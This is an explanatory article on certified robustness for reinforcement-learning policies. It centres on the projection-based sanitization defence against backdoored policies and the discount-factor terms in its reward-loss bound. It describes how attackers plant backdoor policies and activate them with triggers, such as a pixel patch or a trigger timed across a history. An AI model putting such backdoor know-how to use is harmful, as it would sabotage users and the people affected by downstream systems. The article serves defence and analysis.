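# What provable robustness guarantees can and cannot certify for learned policies under adversarial observations

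## Policies, discounted reward and attacks on what the agent sees

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward over many steps. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps an observation to an action or to probabilities over actions. The policy is now usually a neural network. Such policies play video games and control robots.

A policy chooses actions based on its observations, so an attacker who tampers with a camera image or sensor reading can make the agent act badly without changing its environment. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) traces the experimental evidence back to 2017, when several groups showed that altered observations can badly degrade trained policies. Researchers have since proposed many defences. Some are supported only by experiments, while others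 come with a proven bound on how much reward an attacker can destroy.

### States, actions and discounted reward

The usual mathematical model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a probability for each next state. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. A state might be the position of a self-driving car or the health of a patient (Chen, Chi and colleagues, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

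The last ingredient is the discount factor, gamma (γ), a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy in a state s is the discounted total that the agent can expect from there on:

V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. An optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state at once. Every ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions has at least one such policy.

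If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the discounted sum cannot exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is called the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99 it is 100, the value of an agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step forever. The effective horizon is also roughly the number of steps that matter. At γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps ahead counts about half as much as a reward now, and the first 100 steps account for about 63 per cent of the total weight.

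The strength of any bound depends on the ceiling. A proved loss of at most 5 is a strong result if the value can reach 100 but a weak one if it can only reach 10. With γ = 0.99, a proved loss of at most 150 excludes nothing, because 150 is above the ceiling.

### The attack, step by step

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formally modeled observation attacks as a state-adversarial MDP. This is an ordinary MDP plus a perturbation set B(s), which contains the false observations the attacker may show the agent when the true state is s.

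1. The environment is in state s, and the attacker knows it.
2. The attacker picks an observation from B(s).
3. The agent sees only that observation and acts on it as if it were the truth.
4. The reward and the next state follow from the true s and the action that the agent took.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a car that plans its route from GPS. Because the reading is wrong, the car plans around the wrong position for a wall and drives into it, though the wall has not moved.

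In the worst case, the attacker chooses the false observations that make the agent's value as low as possible. Zhang and colleagues let that choice depend only on the current state. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lets it depend on the whole history of states, so the attacker can plan over many steps.

The partially observable MDP, a standard model of imperfect sensors in reinforcement learning, does not fit adversarial observations. In that model, each state produces its observations with fixed probabilities, like a thermometer with a known error. Under attack, as Kaplowitz and colleagues point out, the probabilities depend on the attacker's strategy, which the attacker can tailor to the policy.

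In an attack on the environment's dynamics, the agent sees the true state, but the adversary changes what happens next. Zhang and colleagues mention changes in physical parameters such as mass and length. A robust MDP models such attacks by using the worst transition probabilities from an allowed set. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the result that, for tasks with a finite table of states, robust value iteration converges to the best policy under the worst such attack. That result gives no protection against false observations, because it assumes that the agent knows the true state.

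*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) explains that when an attacker controls only the observation, any loss comes from the agent choosing a poor action, since the dynamics and rewards stay the same. A false observation that leaves the action unchanged causes no loss. This is why several of the proofs start by limiting how much the action probabilities can change.

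### Small changes and planted triggers

Attackers can alter observations in two rather different ways, and a guarantee against one need not cover the other.

A perturbation counts as small if it stays within a fixed distance of the true observation. Researchers typically measure this distance by the largest change to any single coordinate, the L∞ distance, which makes B(s) a box around s. Others use straight-line distance, L2. The choice matters because the same change can be much larger in L2 than in L∞. On an Atari game screen of 84 by 84 grey pixels, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, an L∞ limit of 1/255 lets the attacker shift all 7,056 pixels by one shade of grey. The L2 distance of that change is 84/255, or about 0.33. The attacker exploits whatever sensitivity training left in the policy, rather than anything planted there.

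An attacker can train a backdoor policy, which acts well on ordinary observations but harmfully when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears, and give it to a user who lacks the means to train their own policy. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) gives the example of a 3×3 patch of pixels in the corner of the screen. If the patch turns nine black pixels white, the largest change to any pixel is 1, which is 255 times the limit in the Atari example, and the straight-line distance between the original and altered observations is 3. A theorem about small changes does not apply to an observation that far away. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) also places backdoors among the attacks that the usual certificates do not cover.

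The harm can also arrive late. Bharti and colleagues construct a toy problem whose states are points in a plane. From the starting state F, going left earns nothing on the first step and 1 on every later step, while going right earns 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. With γ = 0.99, left is worth 99 and right is worth 1. The attacker shows the agent a point well above F that it never visits in normal use, where the planted behaviour is to go right. This one false observation reduces the value from 99 to 1 but raises the immediate reward from 0 to 1, so someone who checked only the immediate reward would miss the harm.

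Since a trigger may be large, a proof needs some other restriction on the attacker. Bharti and colleagues cap the average size of the altered observations, which still allows an occasional very large trigger. Their proof relies mainly on a restriction on the trigger's direction.

### Covariance, principal directions and projection

In a two-dimensional example, the states that an agent visits in a trigger-free environment form a long thin cloud of points along the diagonal, centred on the origin. The covariance matrix summarises the cloud's shape by how much each coordinate varies and how closely the two rise and fall together. Here, each coordinate has variance 2 and the covariance between them is 1.9.

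The principal directions are the perpendicular directions along which the cloud is widest and narrowest. They are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the variance along each one is its eigenvalue. In this example, the cloud is widest along the diagonal, with variance 3.9, and narrowest perpendicular to it, with variance 0.1.

Projection onto the diagonal moves every point to the nearest point on it. The clean state (2.2, 1.8) moves to (2, 2), so the agent loses a little detail. The average squared distance that points in the cloud move is 0.1, which is the variance along the direction that projection removes.

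If an attacker adds the trigger (5, −5), which is perpendicular to the diagonal, the agent would see (7.2, −3.2). Projection also sends this point to (2, 2), which removes the trigger, and it would do so even if the trigger were a hundred times larger. But a trigger of (5, 5) lies along the diagonal, so projection leaves it unchanged.

Bharti and colleagues build their defence on the same geometry in D dimensions. They define the safe subspace as the span of the d directions in which clean states vary most, and project each observation onto it before the policy acts. Because projection is linear, projecting a state plus a trigger gives the projected state plus the projected trigger. The projected trigger is zero whenever the trigger is perpendicular to the safe subspace. In their toy problem, the safe subspace is the horizontal axis and the trigger points straight up, so projection returns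 the observation to F.

A user does not know the true covariance matrix and has to estimate it from recorded clean states. The estimated subspace therefore lies at a slight angle to the true one, and some of the trigger gets through.

### How strongly a policy reacts

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Suppose that a driving policy brakes, coasts or accelerates with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on the true observation, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on a false one. The largest difference is for braking, so the distance is 0.2. For a finite list of actions, the distance also equals half the sum of the absolute differences, here half of 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no action in common. One can pair the two random choices so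 that they differ only 20 per cent of the time, and in that sense the attacker changes one action in five.

The Lipschitz constant L connects this to the size of the attack. It limits how fast the action probabilities can change as the observation changes. Bharti and colleagues define it by

‖π(s) − π(s′)‖₁ ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖₂

for every pair of observations s and s′. On the left is the sum of the absolute differences between the action probabilities, which is twice the total variation distance. On the right is L times the straight-line distance between the observations.

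The one-shade change to the Atari screen is a distance of 0.33. If L = 0.5, the left side is at most about 0.165, so the attacker changes the action in at most about 8 per cent of cases. If L = 100, the limit is 33, which guarantees nothing because the left side can never exceed 2.

A policy that always goes left can become one that always goes right only if the left side of the Lipschitz inequality reaches 2, which requires moving the observation by at least 2/L. With L = 0.5, that distance is 4. A perturbation limited to 0.33 cannot move the observation that far, but a trigger can. Bharti and colleagues place the false state in their toy problem far enough from F for the reversal to respect the Lipschitz limit. A smooth policy can therefore still contain a backdoor if the backdoor is far enough from the states of normal use.

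### Certificates and tests

A certificate is a proved lower bound on performance, or a proved statement about actions, that holds for every attack in a stated class. Readers need to know which attacks it covers, what quantity it bounds and with what probability it holds.

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) gives a lower bound on a policy's expected total reward over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish). The bound covers every attacker who keeps the total L2 change to the agent's observations over the episode within a fixed budget, including attackers who adapt as the episode unfolds. It holds with 95 per cent confidence because it is calculated from the policy's average reward over 10,000 episodes without an attacker, which is only an estimate of the expected reward. A single episode may still go badly even when the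 bound holds.

Other certificates cover one action at a time, proving that the policy would choose the same action for every observation in B(s). If this holds at every step, perturbations within B(s) cannot lower the total reward. Kumar and colleagues note that if it fails at even one step, the resulting bound on total reward becomes vacuous or impractical to compute.

Some methods give a deterministic bound by tracking the full range of possible inputs through the network. Sampling methods, such as that of Kumar and colleagues, give a bound that holds with high probability. The guarantee of Bharti and colleagues is also probabilistic, because it depends on which clean states the user happened to record. It holds with probability at least 1−δ, and a smaller δ requires more samples.

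In a test, by contrast, a researcher runs chosen attacks and records the reward that the policy keeps. The true worst case is at least as bad as the worst result found, and may be much worse. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, give this weakness as a reason for certification. They note that after defences did well in experiments, other researchers designed attacks to get around them.

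The certificate thus gives a lower bound on worst-case performance and the test gives an upper bound, as *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) explains for image classifiers. If a policy has a certified reward of 60 and earns 90 under the strongest attack anyone has tried, its worst-case reward lies between the two, but we cannot tell from the gap which number is closer. Kumar and colleagues had this problem with their own agents, which kept far more reward under attack than the certificate guaranteed. They could not tell whether the certificate was loose or the attack was weak.

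Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, observe that a single counterexample inside the certified set refutes a certificate, whereas a reported success rate already allows for failures. They also show that a test's result can depend heavily on which inputs are tested. A standard attack on one adversarially trained image classifier succeeded on 36.82 per cent of ordinary images. They had also deliberately mislabelled 1 per cent of the training images. Among those whose wrong label the classifier had learned, an attack of the same permitted size restored the true label in 91.10 per cent of cases. The second figure does not estimate everyday risk, since these images were chosen for having predictions that are easy to change, but it shows that an average can hide inputs that are much more vulnerable.

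A useless policy can also satisfy a certificate about actions. A policy that ignores its observations never changes its behaviour under attack, so it passes any stability check, however little reward it earns. Cullen and colleagues make the same point with a classifier that always gives the same answer, which receives a certificate for every input even though most of its answers are wrong. A lower bound on total reward is less prone to this problem, because a useless policy gets a low bound.

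## What it means for a policy to be approximately optimal under triggered inputs

Bharti and colleagues consider a user who downloads a policy that may contain a backdoor, then projects every observation before the policy acts on it. They prove a bound on how far total reward under attack can fall below the best possible in a clean environment. In their abstract, they call this "ε approximate optimality", which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

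### The user and the attacker

The user has downloaded a policy because training one would cost too much. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same situation in mobile networks, where operators buy control policies from outside vendors as closed software. An operator cannot retrain or inspect such a policy, and can only feed in observations and see which actions come out. Bharti and colleagues rule out only retraining, but their defence also suits this more restricted user because it needs no access to the network's weights.

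*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar agents, classifies this kind of backdoor as a supply-chain attack, even if the trigger later arrives through the camera. The attacker planted the backdoor before the user received the policy.

The attacker prepares a backdoor policy π† and a trigger function f. The backdoor policy copies an optimal policy on every state that the optimal policy reaches in the clean environment. On other states, the attacker can choose any behaviour that keeps π† as a whole within the Lipschitz limit L. A user who tests π† in a clean environment will therefore see optimal behaviour, however long the test lasts.

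The trigger function takes the true states so far and returns a vector, which the attacker adds to the current state. At step t the agent observes

sₜ + f(s₀, s₁, …, sₜ)

and acts on it. The vector can be zero, which means no attack at that step. Since f depends on the history, an attacker could let a car pass the same junction nine times and show the trigger on the tenth. The car would then act differently in the same true state, even though its policy has no memory.

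The vector must be perpendicular to the safe subspace, and the average length of the altered observation can be at most B. The limit on direction is a serious restriction. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) built a trigger out of a missing brick in the game Breakout, and the projection did not remove it.

Some backdoors do not fit this model. In competitive games, an opponent can activate a backdoor by making a particular sequence of moves. The agent then sees the true state, so there is no added vector to remove. In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) designed their own defence partly because projection does not directly apply to such triggers.

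### The sanitization algorithm

The user needs temporary access to an environment that is certain to contain no trigger. For a car, Bharti and colleagues suggest a few days of driving in an enclosed facility. The algorithm then has four steps.

1. Run the backdoor policy for n clean episodes and record one state from each.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of the recorded states.
3. Find the eigenvectors of this matrix and keep the d with the largest eigenvalues. Their span is the estimated safe subspace.
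4. During deployment, project every observation onto this subspace and give the result to the policy.

The user takes only one state per episode because the theorem requires independent samples and neighbouring states resemble each other. The theorem also assumes that early states turn up more often than late ones, with step t weighted by γᵗ, as in the value. But in experiments, Bharti and colleagues found that about 2n correlated states worked as well as n independent ones.

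For simplicity, the theorem also assumes that clean states average to zero. If they do not, the user can subtract the average before projecting and add it back afterwards, as Uddin and colleagues do.

Bharti and colleagues' experiment with the Atari game Boxing is a simple example of projection. The agent observes 32 bytes of the console's memory, one of which is always zero in normal play. The attacker writes 255 into that byte. Clean states never vary in this direction, so it is not among the directions the user keeps, and projection sets the byte back to zero.

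The computation is much heavier for images. In Vyas and colleagues' version of Breakout, an observation is a stack of four 84 by 84 images, so the dimension D is 28,224 and the projection matrix has about 800 million entries. The number of operations needed to find the eigenvectors grows with D³, though the user only has to find them once. They report that the algorithm took several days on Breakout, longer than training the agent, which is awkward because the method is intended for people who cannot afford to train. Uddin and colleagues' case was much easier, with 160 dimensions and 20 directions to keep. They store only those 20 directions, so each projection takes about 6,400 multiplications.

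### What projection does in the toy problem

In Bharti and colleagues' toy problem, going left from F earns 1 on every step after the first, so its value is

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ),

which is 99 at γ = 0.99. A single false observation sends the agent right and leaves it with 1. After that, the agent is in a state from which it cannot recover, and the attacker can leave. As γ approaches 1, the clean value grows without limit while the attacked value stays at 1.

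Let B be the false observation, directly above F. (This B is a point, not the limit on the length of observations.) When the user runs the policy in the clean environment, it keeps going left from F, so every recorded state lies on the horizontal axis. If at least one of those states is not at the origin, the algorithm with d = 1 finds exactly that axis.

During deployment, projection maps B back to F, so the agent goes left and earns 99. The user loses nothing, because clean states in this problem have no vertical detail for projection to discard.

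In real data, clean states might scatter slightly above and below the axis, and the estimated axis might be one degree off. Suppose F is at the origin, L = 0.5, and B is four units up, the shortest distance that permits a complete reversal. Projection now sends B to a point 4 × sin 1°, or about 0.07, away from F. The action probabilities there can differ from those at F by at most 0.035 in total, so the agent goes right at most 1.75 per cent of the time. Counting only this one decision, its expected value is at least 97.3. The estimation error in the theorem covers losses like this one, and the user can reduce that error by recording more clean states.

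### The theorem

Let V* be the optimal value in the clean environment, and let V_attacked be the value of the sanitized policy while the attacker is using f. If the assumptions hold and the user records enough clean samples, then with probability at least 1−δ,

V* − V_attacked ≤ [L/(1−γ)²] · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε.

The left side is the reward lost. On the right, λ_{d+1} to λ_D are the variances of clean states along the directions that projection drops. Their sum is the average squared distance between a clean state and its projection onto the true safe subspace. The user chooses ε and δ in advance, and smaller values require more samples.

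The square-root term is the approximation error, which does not depend on the trigger. The policy learned to act on complete observations, and projection removes some of their detail, so performance can drop even without an attack. Chen and colleagues' Breakout results fit this account. On clean observations, the backdoor policy's average score was 22.93 without a defence and 21.46 with projection, a drop of about 6 per cent. With projection, the average was the same when the trigger was present.

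The proved limit on this loss in value can be far larger. For the two-dimensional cloud of clean states whose narrow direction has variance 0.1, with L = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, dropping that direction gives an approximation error of 0.5 × 10,000 × √0.1, or about 1,580. Since the value cannot exceed 100, the theorem guarantees nothing here. The dropped variance would have to be one millionth to bring the approximation error down to 5.

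So the policy is guaranteed to be ε-approximately optimal only when the dropped variances are all zero, as with an unused byte. Otherwise the bound is ε plus a fixed amount that more clean data cannot reduce.

Uddin and colleagues, who restate the bound for mobile networks, are right about n but misleading about d when they write that both errors vanish if the user chooses the two appropriately. Keeping all D directions makes the approximation error zero, but it also leaves no direction perpendicular to the safe subspace. Projection then changes nothing, and the theorem covers only an attacker who never adds a trigger. In their data, the dropped variance fell from 42.5 with 4 directions kept to 0.69 with 80. Even at 0.69, with their γ of 0.99, the approximation error is about 8,300 times L. For rewards between 0 and 1, L would have to be below about 0.012 for the bound to be informative.

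### Reading the bound

Epsilon is an amount of discounted reward, not a percentage, so how much it matters depends on the size of the clean optimum. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2019) follows the same standard usage, defining a policy as ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the optimum in every state. Some of the older results it lists allow ε as large as 1/(1−γ), which makes every policy ε-optimal if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

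Bharti and colleagues' version is weaker in one respect, because it averages value over the possible starting states. Suppose the clean optimum is 100 from every starting state and the proved bound on the total loss, including the approximation error, is 5. The agent could still lose all 100 from a starting state that occurs in one episode out of twenty.

Chance during an episode creates the same problem. A policy that earns 100 in 95 per cent of episodes and 0 in the rest has an expected return of 95, so it satisfies the bound. If a return of 0 means a crash, few people would call that policy safe. *R2L* (2025) notes more generally that expected return ignores how much outcomes vary. One alternative is conditional value-at-risk, the average return over the worst episodes, up to a chosen fraction of the total. In this example, it is 0 for the worst 5 per cent. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR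 MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) describes conditional value-at-risk as a tool for preventing rare catastrophes.

Because of discounting, a policy with a small proved loss can also fail completely later on. At γ = 0.99, an agent that earns the full reward of 1 per step for 300 steps and nothing afterwards loses only 4.9 of a maximum discounted return of 100. A proof that the loss is at most 5 therefore does not rule out complete failure from step 300 onwards, which a robot that acts ten times a second reaches after 30 seconds.

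Bharti and colleagues' theorem concerns only the reward, so it does not rule out any particular action. An attacker may want a delivery robot to unlock its lid once, at a chosen address. If the reward counts only distance and speed, unlocking the lid barely reduces it, and the bound does not account for any resulting theft. Work on safe reinforcement learning often tracks such harms separately from the reward, as *PNAct* (2025) does in its experiments with backdoors.

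### What the probability covers

The parameter δ limits the chance that the bound fails because the randomly drawn clean samples give a poor estimate of the safe subspace. With δ = 0.05, that chance is at most 5 per cent. This does not mean that 5 per cent of attacks succeed or that 5 per cent of episodes go wrong.

Suppose 10,000 car owners each record their own clean states. On average, at least 9,500 of them get a subspace for which the bound holds, and it keeps holding for them as long as the assumptions do. If the manufacturer instead makes one recording and installs the resulting subspace in every car, the bound either holds for all 10,000 cars or may fail for all of them together, and nobody can tell which from the recording itself.

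If the recording gives an accurate estimate of the projection, the bound holds for every permitted trigger function at once. The randomness of the recording enters the proof only through the gap between the true and estimated projections, which does not depend on the trigger function f. The bound therefore holds even if the attacker knows the estimated subspace exactly and designs a permitted trigger against it.

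### The backdoor is still there

Sanitization does not change the policy itself, so the trigger will work again if the user later removes the projection step, perhaps because it reduces performance by a few per cent.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this kind of defence to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to find them. A defence that doesn't rely on detection is useful because earlier work by Goldwasser and others showed that an attacker can sometimes plant a backdoor that no defender can detect without breaking standard cryptography. For certain prediction tasks, the paper's methods neutralise even these backdoors, and they assume nothing about the supplied model that the user cannot check directly. Bharti and colleagues' method does need assumptions about the supplied policy, including a Lipschitz limit that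 a user without access to its weights would struggle to verify. Unlike washing clean hands, projecting clean observations can also do harm, by reducing the reward.

The original algorithm gives no warning of an attack. Uddin and colleagues add an alarm based on how far projection moves each observation. It goes off when the distance exceeds the 99th percentile for the recorded clean states, so about 1 per cent of ordinary observations will also set it off. When the triggers were perpendicular to the safe subspace, a randomly chosen triggered observation moved farther than a randomly chosen clean one in 98 to 100 per cent of comparisons. When the triggers lay partly inside the subspace, the distance was often little better than chance at telling the two apart. *BehaviorGuard* instead detects unusual action probabilities, so its alarm does not depend on the direction of the trigger, but it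 has no comparable bound on lost reward.

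## How the bound is proved and where the discount factor enters

Bharti and colleagues start with the unprotected policy in the clean environment and change one thing at a time until they reach the sanitized policy under attack. They add up the reward lost at each change to get the total loss. The derivation introduces a factor of 1/(1−γ)², which for many tasks makes the bound too large to guarantee anything.

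### Three changes

Let P be the projection onto the true safe subspace, and let P̂ be the projection onto the subspace the user estimates from clean samples. The proof compares four values, shown here with invented numbers.

| Policy | Environment | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor policy without projection | Clean | 90 |
| Backdoor policy after P | Clean | 86 |
| Backdoor policy after P | Triggered | 86 |
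| Backdoor policy after P̂ | Triggered | 83 |

The value in the top row is V*, because the backdoor policy acts optimally in the clean environment. The total loss is 7, of which 4 comes from projecting clean observations (the approximation error) and 3 from using the estimated subspace (the estimation error). The trigger adds no loss. Nobody could run the policies in the middle two rows, because the true subspace is unknown.

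The trigger costs nothing because projection is linear and removes anything perpendicular to the safe subspace. For a true state s and a trigger f,

P(s + f) = Ps + Pf = Ps.

The policy receives the same input with and without the trigger, so it chooses each action with the same probability. The next state then has the same distribution in both cases, and so does every later state. The policy's value is therefore exactly the same with and without the trigger, however large the trigger is and whenever the attacker shows it.

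This is the only step that deals with the backdoor. The rest of the proof bounds the loss from projecting and from not knowing P. If the trigger lies partly inside the safe subspace, Pf is not zero and the step fails.

### The performance difference lemma

The approximation and estimation errors both come from comparing two policies that act slightly differently. Comparing them directly is awkward because one different action can lead to a different state, where the policies may differ again. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) showed how to reduce the comparison to single steps.

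Their result, the performance difference lemma, uses the action value Q^π′(s, a). This is the expected discounted total if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy π′ from then on. For any two policies π and π′,

V^π − V^π′ = [1/(1−γ)] · average over s of Σₐ [π(a|s) − π′(a|s)] · Q^π′(s, a).

The average is over the states that π visits, with step t weighted in proportion to γᵗ. The sum over actions is the return lost by taking one action from π′ instead of π, when the agent follows π′ afterwards in either case.

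The proof is short. Follow π, and at each step write down

rₜ + γ·V^π′(sₜ₊₁) − V^π′(sₜ).

We multiply each step's term by γᵗ and add up the terms. Each value after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. This leaves the total discounted reward of π minus V^π′(s₀), which on average is the difference we want. On average, each step's term equals the one-step comparison in the lemma.

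In Bharti and colleagues' toy problem, suppose π goes left from the starting state F, and π′ goes right there but acts like π everywhere else. With γ = 0.99, the action value at F is 99 for left and 1 for right. The policies act the same after the first step, so the lemma gives a difference of 98, which matches the difference between their values at F, 99 and 1.

An attacker can choose triggers based on the whole history, so the policy and the trigger together act like a policy with memory. Bharti and colleagues therefore prove a second version of the lemma, with the history hₜ = (s₀, …, sₜ) in place of the state:

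V^π − V^π′ = Σₜ γᵗ · average over hₜ of Σₐ [π(a|hₜ) − π′(a|hₜ)] · Q^π′(hₜ, a).

The action value now depends on the history as well, because future triggers do. The same cancellation works.

### Where the two factors come from

For the approximation error, π is the backdoor policy and π′ is the same policy after P is applied, both in the clean environment. Proving the bound then takes four steps.

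1. The sum over actions is at most the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities, times the largest action value.
2. The largest action value is at most 1/(1−γ), because rewards lie between 0 and 1.
3. By the Lipschitz limit, the sum of absolute differences is at most L times the distance from s to Ps.
4. The average of that distance is at most the square root of its average square, which is √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D).

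Multiplying by the 1/(1−γ) already in the lemma gives the approximation error, [L/(1−γ)²] · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D). One factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from adding up losses over time, and the other from allowing a single changed action to cause a loss as large as the largest possible value.

The lemma averages over the states that π visits, which here are the clean states whose variances are known. If the two policies swapped roles, the average would run over states visited by the projected policy, and those states might lie much farther from the safe subspace.

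For the estimation error, the policies after P and after P̂ both face the same trigger function, so the proof needs the history version. On an observation o, their inputs differ by (P − P̂)o. The length of this vector is at most ‖P − P̂‖ times the length of o, where ‖P − P̂‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. Since the average length of an observation is at most B, the loss is at most

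[B·L/(1−γ)²] · ‖P − P̂‖,

and enough clean samples bring this below ε.

This bound also needs a very accurate estimate to be useful. If the estimated axis in the toy problem is off by one degree, ‖P − P̂‖ is sin 1°, or about 0.0175. With L = 0.5, B = 4 and γ = 0.99, the bound on the loss is then about 349, although the value cannot exceed 100. Lowering the bound to 5 would require an axis accurate to about one seventieth of a degree.

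A 1/(1−γ)² factor in reinforcement learning can also have a different origin. In Kakade and Langford's own final result, the second factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from a possible mismatch between the states the learned policy visits and those an optimal policy visits.

### When the bound is informative

The approximation error is below the largest possible value, 1/(1−γ), only if

L · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) < 1 − γ.

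| γ | Largest possible value | 1/(1−γ)² | L × root of dropped variance must be below | Dropped variance must be below, if L = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.000004 |

The left side of the inequality bounds the average sum of absolute differences between action probabilities, which is twice the total variation distance. At γ = 0.99, the inequality therefore requires a guarantee that projection changes fewer than one clean action in 200. For any γ, the requirement is less than half a changed action per effective horizon.

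Meeting the threshold only ensures that the bound rules something out. To limit the approximation error to 5 per cent of the largest value, the left side must be 20 times smaller than the threshold, and the dropped variance 400 times smaller. The threshold is also stricter if the clean optimum V* is below the ceiling. If rewards are sparse and V* is 20 at γ = 0.99, an upper bound of 20 on the loss already rules out nothing, so the threshold falls from 0.01 to 0.002.

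In some tasks, the approximation error can stay below the ceiling. The bound works best when clean states barely vary along the dropped directions. In their Atari experiments, Bharti and colleagues dropped only directions in which the recorded clean states had a variance below 10⁻¹⁰. They dropped 8 of the 32 directions in Boxing and roughly 8,000 of the 28,224 in Breakout. If the true variances are also that small, then at γ = 0.99 the error is below the ceiling for any L up to about 350 in Boxing and about 11 in Breakout.

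### Absolute and relative error

Since ε is an absolute amount of reward, an ε of 5 is 50 per cent of the largest possible value at γ = 0.9, 5 per cent at γ = 0.99 and 0.5 per cent at γ = 0.999. Raising γ with ε fixed therefore makes the guarantee stricter relative to the largest possible value, which accounts for part of the growth in the sample requirement.

With everything else fixed, the required number of clean samples grows as 1/[(1−γ)⁴ε²]. Suppose that the user instead wants a loss of at most a fraction κ of the largest value, so that ε = κ/(1−γ). Then

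(1−γ)⁴ε² = (1−γ)²κ²,

and the requirement grows only as 1/(1−γ)². Going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies it by 100 instead of 10,000. The approximation error also loses one factor and becomes L/(1−γ) times the root of the dropped variance. Kakade and Langford use this relative scale from the outset, multiplying every value by 1−γ so that it stays within the range of a single reward.

The relative version is better for comparing tasks with different horizons or for judging the policy's performance in a typical step. The absolute version is better when rewards have a fixed meaning outside the task, such as when one unit is a delivered parcel or a thousand pounds. The operator then cares how many units an attacker can make the policy lose, and 1 per cent of a larger total is a larger loss.

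For a game that the agent either wins or loses, the total reward is at most 1 however long the game lasts. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) normalises total reward in this way to separate the effect of the horizon from that of having more reward to lose. The largest action value is then 1, and only one factor of 1/(1−γ) remains in the bound. But the maximum total reward has also dropped to 1, so the threshold for an informative bound does not change.

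### Where the proof overestimates the loss

For example, an agent might earn 1 per step for the right action, with γ = 0.99, and projection might make it take a wrong action 2 per cent of the time. If a wrong action earns 0 and has no later effect, the agent loses 2 of its discounted return of 100. If a wrong action ends all reward for good, the agent loses about 67. The proof's method gives a bound of 400 in both cases, which is 0.04 (the sum of absolute differences in action probabilities) times 100 times 100.

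Half of that comes from using the largest action value when the range of action values would suffice. If every action in a state has a value of about 90, switching between them loses almost nothing. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the sharper inequality, in which the difference between two averages is at most the total variation distance times the range. Since the range is also at most 100, this gives 0.02 × 100 × 100 = 200 without a new assumption. In the table above, it would double the limits on L times the square root of the dropped variance, and so quadruple the limits on the dropped variance itself.

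The bound is still above 100 because it adds up the chance of a mistake at every step and lets the sum exceed 1. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in comparing two slightly different versions of a language model. For an answer of 4,096 tokens (word fragments) and a maximum reward of 1, the standard bound on the error in the estimated improvement was 1,677. Capping the probabilities at 1 reduced it to about 114, and the paper's best bound on the same inputs was 8.2, which is still useless when the reward is at most 1. Capping works better in the 2 per cent example, where limiting the summed chance of a mistake to 1 lowers the bound to about 79. Using the exact chance that the agent has already made at least one mistake lowers it to 67, which equals the loss in the unforgiving task.

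Getting from 67 to 2 requires knowing that the agent can recover from mistakes. Foster and colleagues describe a measure of this from research on imitation learning, where a policy learns by copying an expert. The measure is the most reward that can be lost through one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When that loss is small and does not grow with the horizon, some guarantees have one horizon factor instead of two.

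It is hard to assume that a backdoor policy will recover from a mistake, because the mistake may take the agent to a state that it never reaches in normal use, where the attacker chose how the policy behaves. A user could reasonably expect an honest policy to steer back, but the theorem's assumptions don't guarantee that a backdoor policy will.

There are also tasks where a bound based only on the average change in actions needs the factor 1/(1−γ)². Xu, Li and Yu (2020) give an example in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*. The agent makes a single choice at the start, then earns either 1 or −1 per step forever. The expert makes the good choice with probability 0.9 and the imitator with probability 0.85. At γ = 0.99, their values differ by 9.9. The starting state carries only 1 per cent of the discounted weight, so the average total variation distance between the two policies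 is 0.0005. The bound multiplies this by 2/(1−γ)² and gives 10, which is close to the actual difference.

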